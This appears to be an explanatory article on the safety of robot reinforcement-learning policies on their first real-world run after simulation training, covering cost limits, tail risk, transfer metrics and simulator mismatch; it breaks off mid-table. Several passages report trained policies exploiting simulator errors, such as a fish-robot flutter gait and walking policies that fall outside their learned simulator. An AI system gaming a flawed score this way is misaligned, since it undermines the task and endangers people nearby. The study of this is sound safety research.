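# The safety of a transferred policy on its first run, before it has adapted

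## What is the first run of a transferred policy, and what would make it safe?

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Robots often learn this way in a simulator, a program that imitates the physics of the robot and its surroundings, because a simulated arm can hit a simulated person thousands of times without hurting anybody. First-run safety concerns the harm a trained robot can do after it is switched on in the real world but before it has learned anything from its new surroundings.

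*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case with a UR3e, a small robot arm that had to pick screws and other small objects out of a person's open palm. The gripper can hardly do this without touching the hand, so safety depended on how hard it pressed. The arm was controlled by a policy, the rule (here a neural network) that turns what the robot observes into its next action. The policy took in nine numbers giving the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and put out a small movement in three dimensions. It was trained to earn as much total reward as possible, where reward is a numerical score for its behavior. Reaching the object earned a bonus of 500 points. Contact below 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms, earned more points, and harder contact lost them. Other terms in the reward dealt with jerky movement and with slowing down near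 the hand. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 newtons in 52 percent of trials, compared with 0.2 percent for a policy trained with the full reward.

All of that happened in the source environment, where a policy is trained. Here it was a physics simulator that modelled the human hand as a flat plate with a mass of half a kilogram. The target environment, where the policy is used, was a laboratory with twelve volunteers. The researchers put a limiter on the arm's speed and ran the policy there with no further training. Across 360 handovers, the force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons. The policy did less well on accuracy. In a separate test of 30 reaches, only half ended within a centimetre of the target, and some volunteers moved their hands a little to help the gripper finish.

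Part of that inaccuracy came from the limiter and part from the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides this into a "reality gap", the difference between how the simulator and the real system behave, and a "performance gap", the resulting difference in what one policy achieves in each. People widen both gaps because simulators usually represent them as simple figures with set movements and basic reactions. In *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot trained in simulation to scratch a person's forearm reached 92 percent of its targets in simulation even when the simulated arm moved, but 63 percent when twelve real people moved theirs. A policy may also score well in a simulator by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a policy can endanger the robot, its surroundings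 and anyone nearby.

Adaptation is any change to the policy that uses data from the target environment. The first run is the policy's operation there before any adaptation. Deploying a policy with no training in the target environment is called zero-shot transfer in robotics. *Follow the Gradient* (2021) describes this as the most common way to cross the gap between the training and target environments. A first run can therefore be long and include many episodes, which are attempts at the task from start to finish. The volunteers in Glasgow, for example, dealt with the same policy at the last handover as at the first.

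### Reward, cost and the cost limit

*ContactRL* puts safety into the reward, adding the penalty for hard contact and the bonus for reaching the goal into one total, so either can outweigh the other. The designer has to choose weights that balance them. When Mulkana and colleagues doubled the weight on force without adding the terms for smoothness and approach, the arm became overcautious.

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning keeps two totals instead. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on that state and that action. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lays out, the environment then returns two separate signals: a reward for the task, and a cost, a number that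 records unsafe events. For the arm, the cost could be 1 at every step on which the force passes 50 newtons and 0 at every other. Writing π for the policy, r for reward, c for cost and t for the time step, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

𝔼 is the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode might go, and d is the cost limit. The goal is to do the task as well as possible while keeping the average total cost at or below d.

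Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this model's popularity to convenience. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward and optimise the difference with ordinary methods. The algorithm raises the weight when the average cost exceeds d and lowers it when the average cost is below d.

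On a first run, the person beside the robot needs the expected cost to stay under the limit in the target environment, but a training algorithm with no access to the real world can estimate the expected cost only in the simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines safe zero-shot transfer as meeting the limit in the real environment after learning purely in simulation. In its experiments on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, policies from a standard simulator-based method kept to the limit in simulation but went far over it on the hardware.

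### Three meanings of "safe"

Calling a policy safe can mean that its expected cost in the right environment is under a limit, but it can also mean that the policy will very probably never do anything unsafe. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) write the second meaning as a requirement, usually called a chance constraint, that the system stay inside a chosen set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If δ is 0.01 and the safe states are those with less than 50 newtons on the palm, at least 99 in 100 handovers must finish without the force ever reaching 50 newtons.

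Mestres and colleagues stress that a chance constraint is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost limit d is 25. A policy that leaves the safe set for one step in every episode has an average cost of 1, so it meets the cost limit, but it fails any chance constraint because it never stays safe for a whole episode. A policy that stays safe in 19 episodes out of 20 and is outside the safe set for all of the twentieth meets a 95 percent chance constraint, but its average cost is 50, twice the limit.

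The probability of ever leaving the safe set cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent outside it, so an expected-cost limit of 0.01 would give the 99 percent guarantee. Wachi and colleagues note that researchers use this inequality as a cautious substitute for chance constraints, which are hard to optimise directly. A limit of 25 does not help, because probabilities never exceed 1.

A person with a hand under the gripper might instead want a cap on the worst possible damage, so that the arm cannot do much harm whatever the policy tells it to do. The limiter in *ContactRL* aims to provide one by holding the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. For the gripper's mass of 0.93 kilograms, that means a top speed of about 0.8 metres per second, and the limiter scales back any faster command. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) used a cap on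 motor torque for a similar purpose. Such a cap limits how bad an accident can be but not how often accidents happen, so an arm that bumped every hand it met would still comply. It also limits only the quantity it acts on. The *ContactRL* limiter caps energy by construction, but the peak force of a collision also depends on how abruptly the gripper stops. Mulkana and colleagues chose the figure of 0.30 joules empirically, so it limits force as intended only if real contacts resemble the ones they had in mind.

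### How much harm an average allows

Most methods for CMDPs guarantee, at best, a limit on average cost, which still allows a very high cost in a single episode. Markov's inequality bounds how often this can happen. The chance that a non-negative quantity is at least a is no more than its average divided by a. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) applies a limit of 25 in tests with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Under that limit, the chance of an episode with a cost of 250 or more is at most 25/250, or 10 percent. A policy can reach that bound. If each episode has a 10 percent chance of a cost of 250 and otherwise has no cost, the average is exactly 25 and the policy counts as safe. An observer could easily miss the problem, because ten episodes in a row will have no cost about 35 percent of the time.

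The inequality gives the most that the limit permits, and a real policy may be far better behaved. Tetteh and Fleming measured how some actually behave. They ran policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each, on simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards. Policies from one of these algorithms, constrained policy optimization (CPO), had an average cost of 19 on the easiest task, comfortably inside the limit. In the worst tenth of episodes the average was 139, so that tenth produced nearly three quarters of all the cost. Nor was this the price of getting the job done, for the CPO policies earned about a ninth of the reward that the best performers did. (Those performers broke the limit even on average.)

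Mulkana and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their own method with CPO in simulated handovers. The CPO policies applied less force on average, 6.1 newtons against 9.9, but exceeded the 50-newton limit about twelve times as often.

Better optimisation would not fix this, because the best possible policy under an average limit may be erratic. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which an agent can either stop or repeat a move that brings one unit of reward and one of damage. If the limit is 5 units of damage in every episode, the best policy makes the move five times and stops. If the limit is 5 units on average, the paper's optimal policy repeats the move with probability 5/6 each time. One episode in six then ends with no damage, and about one in fifteen with 15 units or more. *SteinGate* (2026) objects more generally that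 a limit on the average lets many safe runs offset rare catastrophes.

A company that operates ten thousand arms and pays for breakages out of one budget may be right to limit the average damage per run, but the volunteer at the first handover is exposed to only one run. If the policy is frozen and conditions don't change, that run is no riskier than the hundredth. But before the hundredth run, someone has seen ninety-nine results from the real environment, while before the first there are only results from the simulator.

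### How a first run differs from exploration

Safe exploration is an older problem that is easy to confuse with the safety of a transferred policy's first run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it as one of five research problems. An agent that is still learning has to try actions whose consequences it does not know, and some common methods pick those actions at random. The paper gives the example of an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

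A policy can do harm on its first run even if it doesn't experiment. Its weights may be frozen, and it may do exactly what it did in training. Suppose the arm has learned to come in fast and brake just above the palm, but its estimate of the palm's height is 4 centimetres too low. It will brake too late every time. Training rewarded this dangerous action, so telling the agent to take fewer chances won't prevent it.

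This is closer to another entry on the 2016 list, "robustness to distributional shift", the problem of ensuring that a system recognises an environment unlike the one it trained in and behaves sensibly there. The same cleaning robot might clean an office with the harsh chemicals that worked well on a factory floor, or try to wash an office pet with soap. Amodei and colleagues worried most about silent failures, in which a system performs badly but is confident that it is performing well. Later work has divided up the category. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs particular causes of shift with particular safety problems. Held and colleagues complained that research on transfer had ignored what a policy might do before it adapts, and thought both of the 2016 categories relevant.

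The line between exploration and a first run is not perfectly sharp. Many training methods produce policies that choose partly at random, and this randomness carries over into the first run unless someone switches it off. In simulation, Mulkana and colleagues saw it cause jitter and occasional late lurches of the arm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls every interaction with an uncertain environment exploratory, since nobody can be sure what any action will do. On that view, a first run is unintended exploration. The two still differ in practice, because a learning agent can use the information it gains from a risky action to choose its next one, and a frozen policy cannot.

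Vignola and colleagues require every policy that the agent runs in the real environment, including the first one at episode 0, to keep its expected cost under the limit. To meet this requirement on the first run, they assume that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, in every environment consistent with what the designers already know. That knowledge may come from a simulator, as long as the designers can also bound its error. They point out that without assumptions of this sort, no one can certify any policy as safe. A team that has such a bound, and a policy that is safe in every environment the bound allows, has solved the first-run problem before exploration begins.

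## How does first-run safety differ from learning quickly in a new environment?

Most research on moving a policy from one environment to another is called transfer learning, which means using experience of a source task to learn a target task faster. Taylor and Stone (2009) surveyed the field in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* and listed five measures of success. All five are based on reward and compare a learner with transfer to one that starts from nothing. Jump-start is the improvement in initial performance. Asymptotic performance is the level the learner finally reaches. Total reward is everything it earns along the way, and the transfer ratio divides the gain in total reward by what the learner without transfer earned. Time to threshold is how long the learner takes to reach a chosen level of performance.

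Taylor and Stone found drawbacks in each of these and recommended using several together. For instance, it is hard to tell when a learner has stopped improving, and the choice of a threshold can be arbitrary. They thought jump-start appealing but faulted it for covering only the performance before learning occurs, which is the only period a first run has. They focused on how much data a learner needs, which they called the most critical matter in many settings, and used learning time as a proxy for it.

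Eight years later, the typical goal of transfer research was still to need fewer samples in each new environment, and Held and colleagues complained that this research ignored safety before adaptation. This emphasis has continued. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 thesis, notes that the usual measures of transfer are generally defined on reward. It does have a measure called "transfer cost", but this counts the interactions or pieces of advice that one agent passes to another. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) proposes measuring hours of training time as well as the number of samples. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) writes that research on environments that change while an agent is running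 has mostly studied how well performance recovers and has paid less attention to safety during the change.

### Two learners

Suppose two robots are learning to stack boxes in a warehouse. Each stacks 50 boxes in its first episode and can eventually manage 100. The fast learner improves by 5 boxes an episode, so it needs 10 episodes of practice to reach 100. The careful learner improves by half a box an episode, on average, and needs 100 episodes. But in its first episode the fast learner drops a box on a worker, which the designers record as a cost of 200 against a cost limit of 25. Neither robot has any other accident. After 200 episodes the record looks like this:

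| Measure | Fast learner | Careful learner | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the first episode (jump-start) | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Final performance | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Time to reach 100 boxes | 10 episodes | 100 episodes | Fast |
| Total reward | 19,725 | 17,475 | Fast |
| Average cost per episode | 1 | 0 | Careful, though both are within the limit |
| Cost of the first episode | 200 | 0 | Careful |

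The transfer ratio gives the same ranking as total reward, so none of Taylor and Stone's measures puts the careful learner ahead.

The designers could try to fix this by subtracting 1,000 points from the reward for the accident. The fast learner's jump-start would then be terrible, but its total reward would still be the higher of the two because the robot has stacked 2,250 more boxes. Later work can offset an earlier injury in a total, and only a penalty above 2,250 points would reverse the ranking.

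Researchers have compared methods of safe exploration by their average cost over the whole of training, which also hides accidents. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that this average can obscure how severe the unsafe actions were, and proposes measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps instead.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build the difference between reward and safety into the definition of the learning problem. They write π<sub>n</sub> for the policy that the agent runs in episode n, J<sub>r</sub> for its expected reward, J<sub>c</sub> for its expected cost, and π* for the best policy that keeps to the limit. Over N episodes the agent should make its regret as small as possible:

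$$R(N)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_n)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_n)\le d\ \text{ for every } n .$$

Regret adds up the shortfalls in reward across episodes, so an agent can have some poor episodes and still keep its regret low if it improves quickly afterwards. The cost limit, by contrast, applies to each episode separately, as Vignola and colleagues also require. In the warehouse, the fast learner has a regret of 275 boxes and the careful learner 2,525. The dropped box may have been bad luck, but if the fast learner's first policy had an expected cost above 25, it broke the condition at n = 1, and its low regret does not make up for that.

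### Measuring safety at the start

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) adapts Taylor and Stone's measures from reward to cost. Its "safety jump-start" measures how much closer a learner with transferred knowledge is to the cost limit in its first episodes than a learner starting from scratch. Starting below the limit scores the same as starting at it.

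Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this into a formula. Let τ be the first episode in the target environment of a learner with transferred knowledge, and τ′ the first episode of a learner without it. For each episode, c is the total cost or the limit d, whichever is larger. (The total gives slightly less weight to later steps.) The safety jump-start is then

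$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c(\tau)-c(\tau')}{c(\tau')}\right].$$

Lower values of J are better. If the cost limit is 25, and the first episode has a cost of 60 with transfer and 200 without, J is (60 − 200)/200, or −70 percent. This is a large improvement, but the transferred policy's cost is still more than twice the limit.

The score also depends on how much harm the learner from scratch does. If that learner had incurred a cost of 1,000, the same policy doing the same harm would have scored −94 percent. A learner from scratch often starts with more or less random actions, and nobody was proposing to run it near people, so doing less harm than it does is weak evidence of safety.

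Zubia and colleagues describe a score of −100 percent as a fully safe transfer, but in their formula c can never fall below d, so a perfectly safe policy in this example would score (25 − 200)/200, or −87.5 percent. They refer to "excess" cost, which suggests counting only the cost above the limit. The safe policy would then score −100 percent, and the policy with a cost of 60 would score (35 − 175)/175, or −80 percent. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version of the formula was used, and would do better to ask for the raw costs.

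The companion measure, time to safety, uses the number of the first episode from which the learner never again exceeds the limit. Zubia and colleagues subtract the number for the learner with transfer from the number for the learner from scratch, then average the results. This measure treats the limit as a strict boundary, so an episode just over it counts as unsafe, but it ignores how much harm each episode did. In the warehouse, the fast learner is safe from episode 2 and the careful learner from episode 1. That difference of one episode would be the same whether the accident did 26 or 26,000 units of harm.

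The cost of the first episode, or the share of first episodes that exceed the limit, is a simple absolute figure that avoids these problems. Tomashevskiy comes close with EarlyViol, the share of unsafe steps in a fixed window just after the environment changes. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, Tomashevskiy's method reduced EarlyViol from 6.9 percent to 4.4 percent. But the window was 1,000 steps long, and in the main test the traffic conditions changed about every second step, so each window included hundreds of further changes. The unprotected agent's EarlyViol was almost the same as its share of unsafe steps 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change. To measure a first run, the window would have to be much shorter and contain only one change.

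### The policy that does nothing

If safety on the first run were the only goal, the easiest solution would often be a policy that keeps still. Zubia and colleagues point out that doing nothing is safe in many environments, even when their physics vary, but that such a policy is no use for teaching another agent the task. In their setting, a "guide" policy trained in simulation helps a new "student" policy learn in the target environment. They argue that a very cautious guide can even increase the total harm, because a guide that has explored little has little to pass on, and the student may have to discover the dangers itself. A somewhat bolder guide could lead to less harm overall, so they reward the guide for moving about during training, as Yang and colleagues had done.

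Keeping still is not always safe either. A car that stops in the fast lane is a hazard, and a two-legged robot that must constantly balance itself will fall over if its motors do nothing.

Research on safe transfer usually pairs first-run safety with fast learning. Yang and colleagues aim for both a large safety jump-start and a short time to the best performance. Zubia and colleagues minimise the safety jump-start in the worst environment they allow for, while requiring transfer to save a certain amount of learning time.

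### When the two goals agree, and when they conflict

A policy that starts well has less to learn, so the robot spends less time learning and has fewer chances to break something. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) shows both benefits in a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The researchers froze a walking policy learned in simulation and trained only a small correction to it, with about 1 percent as many adjustable numbers. A separate recovery policy took over whenever the robot seemed about to tip too far. Compared with retraining the whole network, this cut fine-tuning time by 46.5 percent. When the robot was learning to trot, full retraining led to an average of 14.25 falls or other failures per training run without the recovery policy and 7.5 with it, while the small correction with the recovery policy led to none.

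These counts cover all of training, so they are weak evidence about the first episode. The correction starts at zero, which means the robot at first does exactly what the frozen policy would have done. Full retraining starts from the same policy. Only the recovery policy offers any protection at that point, and the improvement from 7.5 failures to none must come mostly after learning begins. A method can therefore make adaptation faster and safer without changing how safe the first run is.

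Zubia and colleagues found a clearer case of safety and reward improving together at the start. A guide trained with random disturbances brought the safety jump-start close to −100 percent in difficult conditions, and its student also earned more reward from the beginning than a student with an ordinary guide.

The goals conflict when caution keeps an agent away from the experience it needs to learn. A robot that moves slowly collects less data about fast movement, and one that stays far from every obstacle learns little about how close it can safely go. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this problem with an existing safety layer called ATACOM, which keeps a robot within its constraints but slows its learning, particularly early in training. The paper's method scales down only those actions that head towards a constraint. Held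 and colleagues met a similar conflict with their torque limits. The policy might have to adjust again each time the limit changed, and they accepted slower learning in exchange for safety.

How much safety has to slow learning depends on what the designers start with. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) reports that an agent can stay within a safety limit in every episode, with high probability, and still need almost no extra samples to explore. But it assumes that the agent already has a baseline policy that stays within the limit in the environment it is exploring. Wendl and colleagues rely on a similar policy. Their agent tries new behavior until the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come, reaches the limit, and then a conservative policy takes over. The agent can therefore visit places that the conservative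 policy would have avoided, which is how it learns to do better.

A trustworthy fallback of this kind removes much of the conflict between first-run safety and learning quickly, but a fallback trained in a simulator also carries risk the first time it runs in the new environment.

### A teacher that takes over

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, tried to limit harm during adaptation in a simulated car that had to change lanes on a highway. They first trained a teacher policy in a simpler highway simulation, where it earned reward only for moving, then put an untrained student policy into the target simulation. The cost at each step measured how far the gap to a nearby vehicle fell short of 1.2 seconds of travel. The student drove until the cost at some step passed a threshold, and then the teacher drove for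 the rest of that episode. The threshold rose as the teacher took over less often, which gave the student more freedom.

After training, the student crashed in 1 percent of test episodes in medium traffic, compared with 5 percent for a standard method that learned under a cost constraint without a teacher. The student also drove slightly faster. During training, its average cost was lower than that of the alternatives for most of the 500,000 steps.

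Huang and colleagues do not report a first-episode crash rate for the teacher and student working together, or a safety jump-start. They tested the two separately in the target simulation, where the teacher crashed in 1 percent of episodes and the untrained student in 75 percent. The combined rate probably lies between these, because a car usually gets too close to another before hitting it, which gives the teacher time to act. But the teacher steps in only after the cost has passed the threshold, and by then it may be too late to avoid a crash. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their method formally satisfies the safety constraint.

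Based on these numbers, the first episode would very likely have been safest if the teacher had driven the whole way. That would have been slower, at about 19 metres per second against the trained student's 22, and the student would have had no driving of its own to learn from. Huang and colleagues wanted a good driver by the end of training, so it made sense to let the student start driving, but that choice would be much harder to defend in a real car with passengers.

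Another of their tests is closer to a first run, although they present it as a check on the finished policy. They placed the trained student among vehicles that followed paths recorded on a real highway, US-101. Its crash rate was 9 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent in the simulated traffic. Some of those crashes may be artefacts, because a replayed vehicle cannot brake for a car that was not in the original recording. The four other methods in the same test had crash rates of 10 to 39 percent.

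## Why can a policy that was safe in simulation do harm in reality?

A simulator approximates many things, from the friction of the floor to the time a motor takes to respond, and each approximation can be wrong in its own way. Aljalbout and colleagues list nearly twenty sources of the reality gap, most with a typical symptom, and say that treating the gap as a single thing is a common misconception. Many of these errors only make a robot clumsy, but they become dangerous when the policy operates close to a safety limit or the robot cannot recover from a mistake.

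### Where simulators go wrong

Some errors concern what the robot perceives. Simulated depth cameras usually measure the distance to every point in view, while real ones leave gaps at the edges of objects and, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, on shiny or transparent surfaces. A robot trained only on complete images could drive into a glass door. Simulators often add random noise to sensor readings, but this noise is usually simple, with a fixed spread. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real errors depend on motion, temperature and lighting, and that successive errors are often related. A policy can average out errors that change at every step, but not a camera fault that makes every obstacle look farther away than it is.

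Other errors arise between the policy's command and the robot's movement. Most simulators assume that a motor responds perfectly and at once. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a policy for a soft robotic fish with such an idealised motor, and built an accurate model of the real motor only after the fish had swum. The real motor responded about 14 milliseconds late and held its position far less stiffly than the simulated one. With the same delay, an arm moving at 0.8 metres per second, the top speed in the handover study, would travel another 1.1 centimetres before it began to brake. A battery's voltage also drops under load and with age, which reduces the torque available, so a legged robot may be too weak for a recovery step that always worked in simulation.

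The dynamics, the physical rules that determine how things move, can also differ from the simulation. Suppose a wheeled robot travels at 2 metres per second and has learned to start braking 40 centimetres from a person. If the coefficient of friction is 0.6, it stops in 34 centimetres, but on a wet floor with half the friction it needs 68. An unexpected load also increases the stopping distance if the brakes supply a fixed force, and doubling the mass doubles the distance.

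Contact is especially hard to simulate. Real materials deform, stick and slip, but simulators use simpler models, such as single points of contact or springs. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated can whose speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one physics step while no part of the robot was touching it. The benchmarks in that study counted such ejections as failures of the policy. Simulator errors can therefore make a policy look either better or worse than it is.

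The reward or cost can also leave something out. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot inserts a part, and the simulator may count the task as done when the part reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. Likewise, a safety cost cannot penalize a pinched finger if the simulator models the hand as a flat plate, as the one in the handover study did, so training does nothing to discourage pinching.

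Finally, some things are missing from the simulator or modeled only crudely. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit wrong assumptions about people. For example, if every simulated pedestrian steps aside, the policy may learn to head straight at people because that route is fastest. Engineers also often give real robots virtual walls for safety, which are invisible boundaries that stop the robot, but leave them out of the simulator, so the policy has never learned what to do when one stops it.

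A simulator that was accurate when it was calibrated can also go out of date. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that data from the policy in use may not reveal this. In its example, a shop sells out of its usual order, so the owner can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. Similarly, a robot that has only driven slowly has no data on how its worn tyres would behave in an emergency stop from high speed.

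### Training finds the errors

Training tries an enormous number of behaviors in the simulator and keeps those that score well. Some score well because they are good, and others because the simulator is wrong about them. The simulator's errors are therefore more likely to make the chosen policy look too safe than too dangerous, whereas they would be equally likely to do either if they had not affected the choice.

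Maloney and colleagues' simulator for the robotic fish, for example, calculated thrust from the tail's speed at each instant and ignored the swirling wake that a real tail leaves behind. Tail speed depends on stroke size multiplied by frequency, so in simulation a 30-degree stroke once a second gave the same thrust as a 3-degree flutter ten times a second. When the policy could command the motor directly, training settled on the flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the policy reached the same speed with smaller, more frequent strokes.

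Maloney and colleagues had fitted their model of the water to tail movements of 1 to 4 beats per second. Under direct control, only 44 percent of the power in the tail's movement (measured from its velocity) was below 4 beats per second, so most of it was in a range where nobody had checked the simulator. The researchers expected this gait to fail in water but never ran it on the real fish. Instead, they trained a policy that could only set the shape and frequency of a smooth rhythmic stroke, with a limit on the frequency. Although the motor model was badly wrong, this policy worked in an outdoor pool without further training, coming within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials. A mismatch between simulation and reality does much less damage if it affects only actions the policy can't take.

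*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports a more severe case. The simulator was a neural network that predicted the next movement of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and Singh trained it on 200 seconds of recorded walking. The robot never fell in the recording, so the network had no examples of falls. Singh then trained walking policies inside this simulator, where they fell in at most 0.2 percent of episodes. In a conventional physics simulation, the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes. Training had led them into movements 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that could really walk.

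Singh transferred policies between two simulators and did not use a physical robot. The first simulator also lacked the original method's penalty on uncertain predictions, although adding it did not produce a walking policy either. The study is still useful because it separates a simulator's accuracy from its safety for training. In another experiment, Singh made 18 copies of a published version of the simulator, each adjusted slightly with data from the physics simulation. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet most of the policies trained in 13 of them could not walk properly. The copies' accuracy was measured on recordings of good walking, so it did not show how they would behave when a half-trained policy stumbled into unfamiliar positions.

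Even random simulator errors can make an unsafe policy look safe when an algorithm selects among many policies. Suppose ten policies all have a real expected cost of 30, above a limit of 25, and the simulator's estimate for each is independently 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal odds. The chance that at least one appears safe, with a cost of 20, is 99.9 percent, and an algorithm looking for a safe policy will then choose an unsafe one. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this "simulation optimization bias". It proves that when training uses a limited number of randomized simulators, the best policy's estimated performance is, on average, never too low and usually too high. More simulators reduce that bias but cannot correct an error that they all share.

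Researchers have long known that a high score in simulation may be a sign that a policy will do badly in reality. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) proposed searching for behaviors that score well and that the simulation models accurately, and expected a trade-off between score and accuracy.

### The edge of the constraint

Training under a cost limit can also leave almost no safety margin. If riskier behavior earns more reward, the best policy in the simulator will have an expected cost at or just below the limit. With a limit of 25, a real cost only 5 percent higher than the simulated one would then break the limit.

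Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, call a simulator optimistic if a policy's expected cost is higher in reality than in simulation. A pessimistic simulator makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be but does not cause it to violate the cost limit. With an optimistic simulator, a policy whose simulated cost is right at the limit will exceed it in reality. The obvious remedy is to train with a stricter limit in the simulator, but it is hard to know how much stricter it should be.

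### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, a standard result, gives a worst-case answer. It uses a discounted cost, in which a cost t steps in the future is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a cost 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value. If the cost of each step is at most c<sub>max</sub>, the discounted total is at most c<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ), which is 100 when c<sub>max</sub> = 1 and γ = 0.99.

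The lemma measures mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to the same event. Let ε<sub>0</sub> be this distance for the starting state. Let ε<sub>T</sub> be the distance for the next state, averaged over the situations that the policy visits in the simulator. In the form that Tangri and Calliess give, the expected cost of a policy π then satisfies

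$$\big|J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big|\ \le\ \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This result comes from comparing the simulated robot with the real one, step by step, from the same starting point. If the distance is 0.001, the random events in the two environments can be matched so that both robots reach the same next state 999 times in 1,000. They therefore have a 0.001 chance of parting at each step, and the lemma does not guarantee that they will meet again. In the worst case, the real robot has the maximum cost at every later step and the simulated one has none, a difference of up to 100. The discounted number of steps at which they could part is γ/(1 − γ), or 99. Multiplying 99 by 0.001 and by 100 gives 9.9.

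If the cost limit is 5, an error of one part in a thousand per step could therefore shift the cost by almost twice the limit. No margin would be large enough, since even a policy with no cost in simulation might have a real cost above 5. A longer task allows a larger shift because it gives the robots more chances to diverge and more time to accumulate costs afterwards. If γ were 0.9, which reduces the effective length from about 100 steps to 10, the same mismatch could shift the cost by only 0.09.

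The worst case is plausible. Suppose a robot never does anything unsafe in simulation, but in reality has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of jamming against a person and staying there, at a cost of 1 per step. Its discounted expected cost is about 9.0. If it instead touched the person for one step and then carried on as before, the expected cost would be about 0.1. The per-step mismatch is the same in both cases, so the ninety-fold difference comes entirely from whether the robot recovers.

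The formula is more useful for explaining how errors accumulate than for predicting the cost of a particular policy. With these numbers, any mismatch above about 1 percent gives a possible shift of more than 100, although the cost itself can't exceed 100. Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If both environments are deterministic and the simulated robot ends up a millimetre from the real one, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if they were a metre apart. The lemma assumes that both environments count costs in the same way, so it does not cover harms that the simulator leaves out.

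The average in ε<sub>T</sub> also depends on the policy. A simulator may model ordinary walking almost perfectly but flailing poorly, so its accuracy on walking does not limit the error for a policy that has learned to flail.

### A drone that cannot tilt instantly

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) examines one kind of mismatch, a delay between the command and the movement. Its example is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that flies in a vertical plane and has to tilt to move sideways. Six numbers describe the drone's full state: its horizontal and vertical position, its velocity in each direction, its tilt, and how fast the tilt is changing.

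For training, the researchers dropped the last two numbers. In the simplified simulator, the drone immediately takes on whatever tilt the policy commands. In the full model, a separate inner controller turns the drone towards the commanded tilt, which takes time and can overshoot. The task was to fly to the point (9, 9) without the horizontal position exceeding 9. The goal was therefore on the edge of the safe region, so any horizontal overshoot was a violation.

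Rabiei and colleagues prove that the probability of staying safe for the whole flight in the full model is at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D).$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The largest chance of a violation that training allows in the simplified model |
| L | How strongly an error in tilt changes the probabilities of the drone's next position and velocity |
| e<sub>0</sub> | The expected difference between the actual and commanded tilt at the start |
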